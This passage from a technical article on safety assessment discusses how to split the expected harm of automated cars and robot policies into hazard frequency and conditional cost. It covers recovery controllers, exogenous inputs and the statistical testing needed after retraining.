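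The blocked lane is much more common. It occurs once every 50 hours in fleet data, or 0.02 times per hour, so a car that never reacted would cause fatal injuries at a rate of 0.002 per hour. To meet the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the system may fail in at most 10⁻⁹ / 0.002 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ of cases, or one in two million. Under ISO 26262, Werling and colleagues rate the scenario 2 for exposure, 3 for controllability and 3 for severity, which corresponds to level B.

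Demonstrating this directly would take about two million trials without a failure. The example therefore uses three separate detection systems, based on radar, a camera and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and the vehicle brakes if at least two of them detect the obstacle. In 1,000 trials each, the systems miss the obstacle 0, 1 and 2 times. If they fail independently, the formula that Werling and colleagues use for such a vote gives a failure probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is still 22 times the permitted value.

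Later in the example, a simulation shows that the risk from this scenario alone exceeds the acceptable risk for the whole system, mainly when the car is driving fast. The engineers then limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in neighbouring lanes. The car is therefore already driving more slowly when it reaches a blocked lane, so it has more time to react and any collision is less severe, even though its sensors are no better. In terms of the entry split, the limit makes the mix of hazard entries less dangerous.

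None of these figures describes the real BMW system. Werling and colleagues warn that they chose the examples for clarity and sacrificed some realism, particularly in the numbers.

### How much of the objection BMW answers

The framework addresses part of Warg's objection by restricting what the system can do. A car that stays in one lane of a traffic jam has few ways to change its exposure. In one example, the engineers advise against automatic lane changes because the required failure rate looks unrealistic with the planned sensors. Leaving out lane changes also removes many decisions that could lead to new hazards.

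The first risk assessment is preliminary, and the engineers can correct the rates or move parts of the risk budget between scenarios as they collect data. After release, they monitor the customers' cars. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that the frequencies of hazard scenarios may change over time, possibly because of the automated cars themselves. They suggest that a team work around the clock to examine every automatic emergency stop and shut the system down on stretches of road where unexpected incidents cluster.

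Monitoring scenario rates is much faster than waiting for injuries. At one blocked lane per 50 hours, 10,000 hours of driving would yield about 200 cases. If the cases occur independently, that is enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of about 7%. The same 10,000 hours would be far too few to estimate a fatal-injury rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Until such data exist, a fixed-frequency estimate uses the blocked-lane rate from cars that were already on the road, whose drivers may have changed lanes when they saw a problem far ahead. Suppose, as an invented example, that the automated car stays in its lane and meets a blocked lane every 10 hours instead of every 50. Even if its sensors failed no more often than permitted, its fatal-injury rate would be 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, five times the target.

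### Exposure counted from human drivers

De Gelder and colleagues measured exposure from human driving. Twenty experienced drivers each drove a 50-kilometre route six times in the same car, which gave 63 hours of data. The researchers counted three kinds of scenario in the data and simulated how an adaptive cruise control, with a human driver as backup, would respond to them. To get their estimate for each kind, they multiplied the number of scenarios per hour by the simulated probability of at least a moderate injury.

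| Scenario | Cases in 63 hours | Cases per hour | Injuries per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead slows down | 1,300 | 20.6 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Another car cuts in | 297 | 4.71 | 1.75 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Approaching a slower car | 291 | 4.62 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Other cars cut in less than a quarter as often as the car ahead slowed down, but cut-ins led to three times as many injuries. An error in the cut-in rate would therefore matter most, and that rate probably depends on how the automated car drives. If the automated car left longer gaps than the human drivers did, other cars might cut in more often. If cut-ins doubled and stayed equally dangerous, their injury rate would rise to 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, though cutting into a longer gap is probably less dangerous.

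The last count depends on the driver by definition, because a car counts as slower only if its speed is at most 90% of the following car's. An automated system that drove more slowly would encounter fewer of these scenarios, even in identical traffic. The simulations also take the starting speeds, and the starting gap when another car cuts in, from the human data. So they keep part of the human drivers' entry mix as well as their entry frequency.

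De Gelder and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They found that the counts per hour did not follow a Poisson distribution, and they suggest that the rate varies with the road, the driver and the time of day. They write that the exposure needs to be reconsidered if these factors differ when the automated system is in use. Replacing human drivers with an automated system changes the driver, even on the same route.

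Other models split the risk the same way. In *Corner Case Generation and Analysis for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Sun, Feng and colleagues (2021) multiply the probability of each traffic scenario by the probability of a crash in it. They attribute the crash probability to the car under test, and the transitions between scenes to its surroundings. But each scene describes the vehicles near the test car, so it also depends on where that car has just driven. This matters less for their purpose, because they train the surrounding cars to drive aggressively in order to find crashes, not to estimate how often crashes occur.

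### Choosing the speed while driving

An automated car could estimate its exposure as it drives, rather than rely on a value fixed in advance, and adjust its speed accordingly. Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues propose this as a way to meet the limits in Warg's norm in their research poster, *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*. In simplified form, they multiply the probability of being in a certain kind of scene, the probability that something goes wrong there, and the probability that this ends in harm. The car compares the result with the norm and changes its speed or its planned emergency braking until the result is within the limits.

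In an invented example, pedestrians step into the 50 metres ahead of the car 0.001 times an hour, at any distance with equal probability. The norm allows 0.00005 collisions an hour, or one for every 20 pedestrians who step out. The car must therefore be able to stop within 50 / 20 = 2.5 metres. Ignoring reaction time, the highest speed $v$ from which a car can stop within a distance $x$ when braking at $a$ is

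$$v = \sqrt{2ax}$$

If the car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, its highest speed is 6.3 metres per second, or 23 km/h. Braking this hard could cause a rear-end collision if another car is following closely. Limiting the braking to 4 metres per second squared would reduce the highest speed to 4.5 metres per second, or 16 km/h.

Gyllenhammar and colleagues study the same combination of a jaywalker and a following car. Without the following car, their system could brake harder and so avoid jaywalkers more effectively. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to limits on the speeds and paths the car may plan. In its simulations of the two hazards, using limits for several levels of injury improved safety.

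This is closer than BMW's fixed scenario rates to what Warg and colleagues wanted, because the calculation includes the car's caution. But it still depends on statistics about other people's behaviour, and the poster gives no source for how often pedestrians step out. In the invented example, twice as many jaywalkers would halve the allowed stopping distance and reduce the safe speed from 23 to 16 km/h. If the frequency came from streets with human drivers, and pedestrians stepped out more often once they learned that automated cars slow down for them, the car could be driving too fast for its own norm without detecting it. It would have to keep updating the frequency with data on how often pedestrians step out around automated cars.

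### Evidence from the road

Road data could replace these borrowed frequencies if they showed how often automated cars get into conflicts and who started each one. For BMW's system, Werling and colleagues report only that all field parameters are within the expected norms. They give no mileage or comparison group, so it is unclear whether the car meets more or fewer hazards than a human driver would in the same traffic jams.

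Comparisons with human drivers also depend on which crashes are counted. BMW's comparison excludes collisions caused by other people's misconduct if the system could not have prevented them. This is reasonable when someone crashes into an automated car standing in a queue. It is less clearly reasonable when the automated car brakes abruptly and is hit from behind, because it may have created the conflict even if the driver behind was following too closely.

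Jang's 2026 analysis of US crash reports, described earlier, distinguishes the striking car from the one it hit, but the striking car isn't always the one that started the conflict. Because the method doesn't use mileage, it also can't show whether driverless cars have more or fewer conflicts per kilometre.

Even a total conflict rate per kilometre can hide hazards that automated cars create. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers start 400 conflicts per million kilometres and have to respond to 600 that others start, while automated cars on the same roads start 100 and have to respond to 900. The total is 1,000 for both, but the automated cars have 50% more conflicts that others appear to have started. If the extra 300 happen because people misjudge the cars' unusual braking, a test that takes its conflict rate from human driving would leave them out, and a record of who started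 each conflict would attribute them to the other drivers.

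## When hazard frequency and conditional cost can have separate budgets

A safety team often wants to split the cost budget in two, so that one group can keep hazards rare while another makes each hazard less dangerous. An estimate that holds hazard frequency fixed can't justify this split for a learned policy, because retraining may change both how often hazards occur and how dangerous each one is. Some separation is still possible under any of five extra assumptions: one about the surroundings, one about the emergency controller, and three that limit the policy.

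### Hazards that arrive whatever the controller does

Grid losses don't depend on a reactor's emergency pumps. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, define the same kind of independence for a Markov decision process. They divide the state into an exogenous part $x$, which actions can't affect, and an endogenous part $e$, which they can. In a mobile phone network, for example, the operator controls the settings but not where the customers are. The division is valid if the transition probabilities factor as

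$$P(x', e' \mid x, e, a) = P(x' \mid x)\; P(e' \mid x, e, a)$$

If $x$ alone determines whether the system is in the hazard set, and episodes have a fixed length, then every policy has the same entry frequency $N$. The expected cost is

$$J(\pi) = N \sum_x \mu(x) \sum_e \nu_\pi(e \mid x)\, G(x, e; \pi)$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the mix of arriving hazards, which is also the same for every policy. But the controller's own situation when a hazard arrives has the distribution $\nu_\pi(e \mid x)$, which depends on everything the policy did beforehand.

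The invented car from earlier brakes at 8 metres per second squared when pedestrians step into the 50 metres ahead of it. Again ignoring reaction time, it needs 6.25 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, so it hits 12.5% of the pedestrians. From 20 metres per second it needs 25 metres and hits 50%. The hazard frequency and the braking are the same at both speeds, but the car has four times as many collisions at the higher speed.

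When hazards arrive independently of the policy, the designers can turn the total budget into a limit per hazard. If two hazards arrive per episode and the budget is 0.002, the average conditional cost may be at most 0.001. The policy can't lower this average by adding easy hazards, because it has no control over arrivals. But testing the brakes at one fixed speed isn't enough to check the limit, since the policy chooses the speed.

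Exogenous inputs also make old recordings reusable. The main example in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) is a data centre that has to place virtual machines on servers. Customers' requests don't depend on earlier placements, and the rest of the system is known, so an engineer can replay recorded requests to evaluate any new policy, however different it is from the old one. With recordings from a large cloud provider, the paper's method beat the placement rules in use by 0.1% to 5%.

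The warehouse robot's designers could record how people walk around and replay the recordings for each new policy. This would work even though the robot's stopping distance helps define its hazard set, because each replay would count the new policy's own hazard entries. Replaying would fail if people reacted to the robot. Sinclair and colleagues claim independence only "to a first-order approximation", and small reactions matter more when failures are rare. Driving simulators in which other cars replay a recording also rely on the assumption that those cars wouldn't react.

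*Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) covers inventory control, a textbook example of exogenous inputs because customer demand is assumed not to depend on how much stock a shop orders. That assumption is reasonable for next week's demand, but a shop that keeps running out will eventually lose customers.

Designers can check the assumption against data. Dietterich and colleagues search logged transitions for parts of the state whose next value, given the current one, has almost no statistical dependence on the action or the rest of the state. This works only if the log contains the relevant behaviour. If the old robot always drove slowly, designers can't tell from its log whether people step aside for a fast one.

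Dietterich and colleagues also prove that if the reward is the sum of an exogenous and an endogenous part, the expected total reward splits the same way, and the policy cannot change the exogenous part. The same holds for costs. In an invented example, the warehouse averages 0.010 collisions per shift between human-driven forklifts and 0.002 that involve the robot. If both kinds occur independently and at random, estimating the robot's collision rate alone takes about a sixth as many shifts as estimating the combined rate to the same absolute accuracy.

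Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, show a similar saving for learning. They bound regret, the reward a learner loses compared with the best policy, and only the number of exogenous states appears in the bound's leading terms. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence.

### A recovery controller that stays the same

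Designers can also fix the response to hazards and let the frequency vary, which reverses the nuclear arrangement. Suppose that a separate recovery controller takes over at every hazard entry and keeps control until the system is out of danger. The task policy drives the rest of the time. If the recovery controller never changes, an entry at state $h$ has a fixed conditional cost $G_{\text{rec}}(h)$, and

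$$J(\pi) = \sum_h n(h;\pi)\, G_{\text{rec}}(h)$$

where $n(h;\pi)$ is again the expected number of entries at $h$. The task policy now affects the cost only through these numbers. The designers can charge it for an entry immediately, by giving each action outside the hazard set the cost

$$c_{\text{rec}}(s,a) = \sum_{h \in H} P(h \mid s,a)\, G_{\text{rec}}(h)$$

so training doesn't have to wait for a collision.

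In the earlier invented example, the original robot's failure probability was 0.00025 per entry in an open aisle and 0.004 per entry at a blind corner. If a fixed recovery controller achieves these figures, the budget of 0.002 allows, on average, eight open-aisle entries per shift or half an entry at a corner. A new task policy with 0.8 open-aisle and 1.2 corner entries per shift would have 0.8 × 0.00025 + 1.2 × 0.004 = 0.005 expected failures per shift. The designers could reject it after counting its entries, without testing the brakes again.

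The assumption fails if the entry state omits something that affects recovery, such as brake temperature, or if the controller takes over too late. Before the designers can assign a cost to entries in states that no earlier task policy reached, they have to measure $G_{\text{rec}}$ there.

### Experiments with recovery controllers

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a task policy to maximise reward and a recovery policy to reduce risk. A third network, the safety critic, estimates the probability of a future violation after each action the task policy proposes. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. The critic and recovery policy learn first from recorded violations, such as runs in which the researchers deliberately steered into the nearest obstacle.

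Thananjeyan and colleagues compared their method with five other safe-learning methods on six simulated tasks and with two alternatives on a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles. It achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method in simulation and 3 times as many on the robot, though each algorithm was run only three times on the robot. This ratio doesn't separate how often dangerous situations arose from how the agent responded to them. They also report how often the recovery policy was already active when a violation happened, which is more informative here.

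| Task | Recovery without a model of the system | Recovery that plans with a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze, from camera images | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting a block without toppling others | 95% | 98% |
| The same, with a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot avoiding obstacles | 0% | Not tested |

If recovery is active when a violation occurs, the violation counts toward the conditional cost $G_{\text{rec}}$. If recovery is inactive, the critic has missed the hazard, much like a missed detection in aircraft collision avoidance, and a better recovery policy would not have helped. Every violation on the surgical robot was of this second kind. This division is imperfect because a critic that reacts too late makes the recovery policy look worse.

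The conditional cost wasn't fixed in these experiments, since the recovery policy and the critic kept learning. The critic also estimated the risk of the task and recovery policies together, so the boundary of the hazard set moved whenever either policy changed. Freezing the recovery policy and critic after the initial training might not hurt performance much, since in a test on the block-lifting task, turning off later updates hurt it far less than omitting the initial training.

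Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, use a different rule for taking over. Their backup policy intervenes if the proposed action is riskier than the backup's own choice by more than a threshold $\eta$. In a state where the backup would probably fail too, its own risk is just as high, so it doesn't intervene for no benefit. If the cost estimates are exact, the performance difference lemma gives

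$$J(\text{with intervention}) \le J(\text{backup}) + \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}$$

because each step adds at most $\eta$ to the expected cost. For example, with invented numbers, a backup cost of 0.0005, a threshold of 0.00001 and a discount factor of 0.99 give a limit of 0.0005 + 0.001 = 0.0015. The limit holds for any task policy.

During training, an intervention gives the learner a reward of −1 and ends its episode. This discourages interventions but charges the same for a harmless one as for one that is likely to fail, whereas a charge of $G_{\text{rec}}(h)$ would differ between them. On a simulated running robot, the method had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the constrained methods that Wagener and colleagues compared it with.

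A policy trained with a recovery controller can be unsafe once the controller is removed. In one version of the experiment by Wagener and colleagues, the policy and controller together had no violations in training under a simple intervention rule based on the robot's predicted height, but the trained policy was consistently unsafe when it ran alone. They suspect that the rule rejected every available action in some states, so the policy could not learn how to avoid an intervention there.

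In *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), a frozen, pretrained recovery controller takes over whenever a simulated walking robot leaves a safe region around its upright posture. Compared with standard training, this method reduced falls during training by factors of 255, 43 and 21 on three robots, with final rewards at least as high. These factors exclude the effort of training the recovery controller.

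On the Ant robot, 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on HalfCheetah. A designer who weighted interventions by their consequences would count each one as about 0.087 falls on Ant and about 0.002 on HalfCheetah. The fall rate for a given robot may also change during training. The safe region grows, so recovery starts further from upright, and a frozen controller may then fail more often.

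Other recent papers disagree on whether recovery should keep learning. *SEVI* (2026) advises against learning recovery online on physical robots, because it happens close to failure, where experimenting can cause damage. Its recovery policy also takes over when the safety critic is uncertain about an action, which helps in unfamiliar situations, though these may be unfamiliar to the recovery policy too. *UniIntervene++* (2026) instead updates the rules for taking over, correcting and handing back control as the task policy improves. That could avoid unnecessary interventions, but each update can change the conditional cost, so a designer would have to measure it again.

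### Separate limits on entries and conditional cost

If nothing stays fixed, the designers can still limit both factors. Suppose that a policy has at most $n$ expected hazard entries per episode, and that its conditional cost is at most $g$ from every entry state. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_h n(h;\pi)\, G(h;\pi) \le g \sum_h n(h;\pi) \le n \times g$$

With $n = 4$ and $g = 0.0005$, the total stays within the robot's budget of 0.002. The table applies these limits to the earlier invented policies and to one that meets both.

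| Policy | Entries per episode | Conditional cost | True cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.001 | 0.002 | Breaks the limit on conditional cost |
| Better braking, more hazards | 8 | 0.0005 | 0.004 | Breaks the limit on entries |
| Same braking, fewer hazards | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | Breaks the limit on conditional cost |
| Better braking, some more hazards | 4 | 0.0005 | 0.002 | Meets both limits |

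The separate limits reject the policy that exceeds the budget, but they also reject the policy with the lowest cost because it brakes no better than the original. A limit on the total cost would accept the lowest-cost policy, but the two groups could no longer work independently, because the designers would have to check both factors together after every change.

For a single policy, it's enough if the *average* conditional cost is at most $g$, provided the limit on entries also holds. Without the limit on entries, the policy could enter extra easy hazards to lower its average. Requiring $g$ at every entry state keeps the limit valid even if the robot changes its routes and meets a harder mix of hazards, as long as its emergency behaviour stays the same.

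Requiring the same $g$ everywhere may be too strict if some hazards are naturally harder. Designers can instead limit both the number of entries $n_k$ and the conditional cost $g_k$ for each kind of hazard $k$, which gives $J(\pi) \le \sum_k n_k\, g_k$. For example, they might allow 3.2 open-aisle entries at 0.000125 each and 0.8 corner entries at 0.002 each, for a total of 0.0004 + 0.0016 = 0.002. The earlier policy that moved to a route with more corners would exceed the corner limit with 1.2 entries, even though its total is still 2.

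This method fails if any entry state has a conditional cost above $g$, even if the average is low. Both groups must also use the same definition of the hazard set, since its boundary determines which factor a cost belongs to.

### Limiting the chance of entry at every step

The designers may not trust training to respect a limit on expected entries. They can instead forbid actions that are too likely to lead into the hazard set. If every allowed action outside it has an entry probability of at most $q$, then over $T$ steps

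$$N(\pi) \le qT$$

For 1,000 steps and a limit of 4 entries, $q$ is 0.004. The result holds for any policy that uses only allowed actions, so it still holds after retraining.

A uniform limit leaves much of the budget unused, however. The original robot averaged only 2 entries per shift, but a limit of 0.004 per step would forbid its normal driving in the busy aisles, where it entered the hazard set 0.01 times per step. The designers could instead give the robot an allowance of 4 expected entries at the start of a shift and subtract the entry probability of each action it takes. The robot could then use more of the allowance in busy aisles and less elsewhere. Once the allowance ran out, it would need an action that can't lead to an entry, such as parking in an enclosed bay.

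Such an action doesn't always exist. If someone runs towards the robot, even standing still may lead to an entry. Errors in the estimated probabilities also add up, so an error of 0.001 per step allows one extra entry per shift.

Goodall and Belardinelli (*RECREG*, 2026) apply limits of this kind to failures instead of entries. The task policy may take an action at step $t$ only if the probability of a violation is below $\epsilon_t$, assuming a backup policy takes over immediately afterwards. They state that if these limits sum to at most $\epsilon$, and the backup's own risk at the start is below $\epsilon$, then the total violation probability is at most $\epsilon$ for any task policy.

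A careful designer would add the backup's starting risk to that total. In a hypothetical case, the backup controls the first step and has a 0.0009 chance of a collision there. The task policy controls the rest of the episode and uses nearly all of its limits, which add up to 0.001. The total risk is then about 0.0019, even though both conditions hold.

Goodall and Belardinelli also find that equal limits at every step are usually too conservative. They recommend keeping a running budget and subtracting only each action's immediate risk. Subtracting the full future risk would count later dangers repeatedly, as would adding up the cost-to-go at every hazard entry. The method reached the required safety level in almost all of their tests on small simulated problems, and most of the exceptions were in the larger problems.

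### Multiplying the old estimate

The last assumption limits how much the entries may change between two policies. Let $\kappa$ be the largest ratio of new to old entries at any state, so that $n(h;\pi') \le \kappa\, n(h;\pi)$ for every $h$. If $F$ is the fixed-frequency estimate for the new policy, which uses the old entries and the new conditional cost, then

$$J(\pi') = \sum_h n(h;\pi')\, G(h;\pi') \le \kappa \sum_h n(h;\pi)\, G(h;\pi') = \kappa F$$

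For the robot whose entries rose from 2 to 8 with the same mix, $\kappa$ is 4 and the bound is 4 × 0.001 = 0.004, which equals the robot's true cost. The policy that used more corners halved its open-aisle entries and tripled its corner entries, so the largest ratio is 3 and the bound is 0.003, compared with a true cost of 0.0025. Its total entries stayed at 2, so a designer who compared only totals would have used a ratio of 1.

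The earlier bound on policy changes adds a penalty, which was about a hundred times the robot's budget. Multiplying by $\kappa$ instead keeps a rare failure rare if $\kappa$ is small, but $\kappa$ is infinite if there is even one entry state that the old policy never reached.

It is also hard to guarantee a small $\kappa$ without running the new policy. Even if no action becomes more than 1% more likely in any state, a 1,000-step episode can become $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, times as likely. Guaranteeing a ratio below 3 requires keeping the increase within about 0.1% per action. In practice, the designers would run the new policy and compare each kind of entry with the same kind under the old policy.

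### How many tests the two limits need

Entries are frequent, so estimating their rate takes little data. The robot with 8 entries per shift would produce 800 in 100 shifts. If those entries are independent, the relative standard error of the estimated rate is $1/\sqrt{800}$, or about 3.5%.

Conditional cost is harder to measure because failures are rare. Suppose the designers want 95% confidence that the failure probability per entry is below 0.0005, and they expect no failures in the test. If the probability were exactly 0.0005, the chance of seeing no failure in $m$ independent entries would be $(1 - 0.0005)^m$, which falls to 5% at about 6,000 entries.

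A policy's failure probability must be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing such a test. A policy with a true failure probability of 0.0004 meets the limit, but it would get through 6,000 entries without a failure only 9% of the time. If the designers decide in advance to accept one failure, they need about 9,500 entries for the same confidence.

The separate tests still take fewer steps than a test of the total. In the simulator, 6,000 trials of 5 steps each take 30,000 steps, and counting entries over 100 full shifts takes another 100,000. Showing directly that the total is below 0.002 would take about 1,500 shifts, or 1.5 million steps, again assuming no failures.

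The 6,000 entries must be independent draws from the current mix. Restarting 30 times from each of 200 recorded entries gives 6,000 trials but only 200 starting states. If 1 in 200 entries in the mix is especially dangerous, the recordings have a 37% chance of containing none of that kind, and more restarts from the same recordings won't find it.

Passing the test is also weak evidence about rare kinds of entry. If a fifth of the 6,000 entries are at corners, the designers have 1,200 failure-free corner entries, which show only that the failure probability at corners is below about 0.0025. If retraining raised the share of corners to three fifths, corners alone could contribute up to 0.6 × 0.0025 = 0.0015 failures per entry, three times the limit. To show that both kinds meet a limit of 0.0005, the designers need about 6,000 entries of each. This bounds only the average for each kind, so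 to show that the limit holds at *every* entry state, they must also argue that the states within a kind are similar.

### Reweighting old data

If the new policy only changes the mix of entries, the designers can correct the old results instead of repeating them. They give each old entry at $h$ the weight $w(h) = n(h;\pi') / n(h;\pi)$. With $C_i$ as the cost of recorded entry $i$, the estimate from $m$ old episodes is

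$$\hat{J}(\pi') = \frac{1}{m} \sum_i w(h_i)\, C_i$$

This assumes that the emergency behaviour is unchanged and that the old data include every kind of entry the new policy meets. In the corner example with the original brakes, 10,000 old shifts would produce about 4 collisions in open aisles and 16 at corners. With weights of 0.5 for open aisles and 3 for corners, the weighted total is 4 × 0.5 + 16 × 3 = 50 collisions, or 0.005 per shift, the same figure as before. The largest weight is $\kappa$, so when $\kappa$ is large, a few old entries may determine most of the estimate.

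Finding these weights requires counting the new policy's entries. If the old policy chose its actions at random with known probabilities, the designers could in principle avoid even that, by weighting each old episode by how much more or less likely the new policy makes it:

$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi'(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

This product becomes unreliable over a long episode. If the ratio at each step varies independently by about 10% around 1, the mean square of the product over 1,000 steps is again $1.01^{1000}$. About 21,000 old episodes would then provide as much information as one episode of the new policy.

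The method can also fail completely when a controller always chooses the same action in a given state, because such a controller has no probability density to put in the denominator. Daneshmand and colleagues faced this problem when training the task policy on data that the recovery controller had partly produced. With random recovery controllers, the weights existed, but the variance of the training signal was up to 13 orders of magnitude higher than with their own method.

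Their method leaves the recovery steps out of the policy's gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy, but still includes the rewards that follow. This is correct because the recovery controller doesn't depend on the parameters being trained. Recovery steps also drop out of the weighting when comparing two task policies that share a recovery controller. The ratio of action probabilities at each recovery step is 1, so only the task policy's steps need weights.

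### Simulating rare failures in stages

When failures are too rare for ordinary trials, the designers can use multilevel splitting with the nested danger levels described earlier. They run full episodes and save the complete state each time the robot first comes within stopping distance of someone. They start new runs from these states with fresh random numbers, save the states in which the new runs first reach half that distance, and start more runs from those. Multiplying together the fractions of runs that reach the next level at each stage gives the failure probability.

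In the earlier invented example, these fractions were 0.8, 0.05 and 0.05, giving a failure probability of 0.002. A direct estimate with a standard error of 10% takes about 50,000 shifts. Splitting could reach the same accuracy with about 3,800 runs per stage, or 11,500 in total, many of them shorter than a full shift. The advantage grows as failures become rarer. For a failure probability of one in a million, six stages with a probability of 0.1 each would need about 32,000 runs in the best case, compared with 100 million full episodes for a direct estimate.

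These figures assume that all the saved states at a level are equally dangerous. In the example they aren't, because a collision is much more likely if the person's back is turned. Of about 190 states saved at half the stopping distance, only around 19 would have the person's back turned, and chance variation in that number raises the standard error to about 16%. Making more copies of the same 190 states would hardly help, so the designers need more independent arrivals at that level.

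### What to measure again after retraining

How much the designers must repeat depends on which part of the system has changed.

| What changed | Measure again | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy, with the same recovery controller | Entries of each kind, and conditional costs in new entry states | Conditional costs in tested entry states |
| Recovery controller only | Conditional costs, and entries after the first | Probabilities of first entry |
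| One policy that handles both | Entries and conditional costs | Recordings of exogenous inputs |
| People's reactions to the robot | Recordings, entries and conditional costs | Tests of parts, such as braking distance |

A new recovery controller can change the number of later entries even if the task policy stays the same, so the designers need full episodes as well as short braking trials.

It makes sense to count entries before testing conditional cost, since a policy that exceeds the entry limit needs no further tests. If the robot averaged 8 entries per shift over ten shifts, the standard error would be 0.9. That average is far enough above the limit of 4 to reject the policy without running any braking trials.
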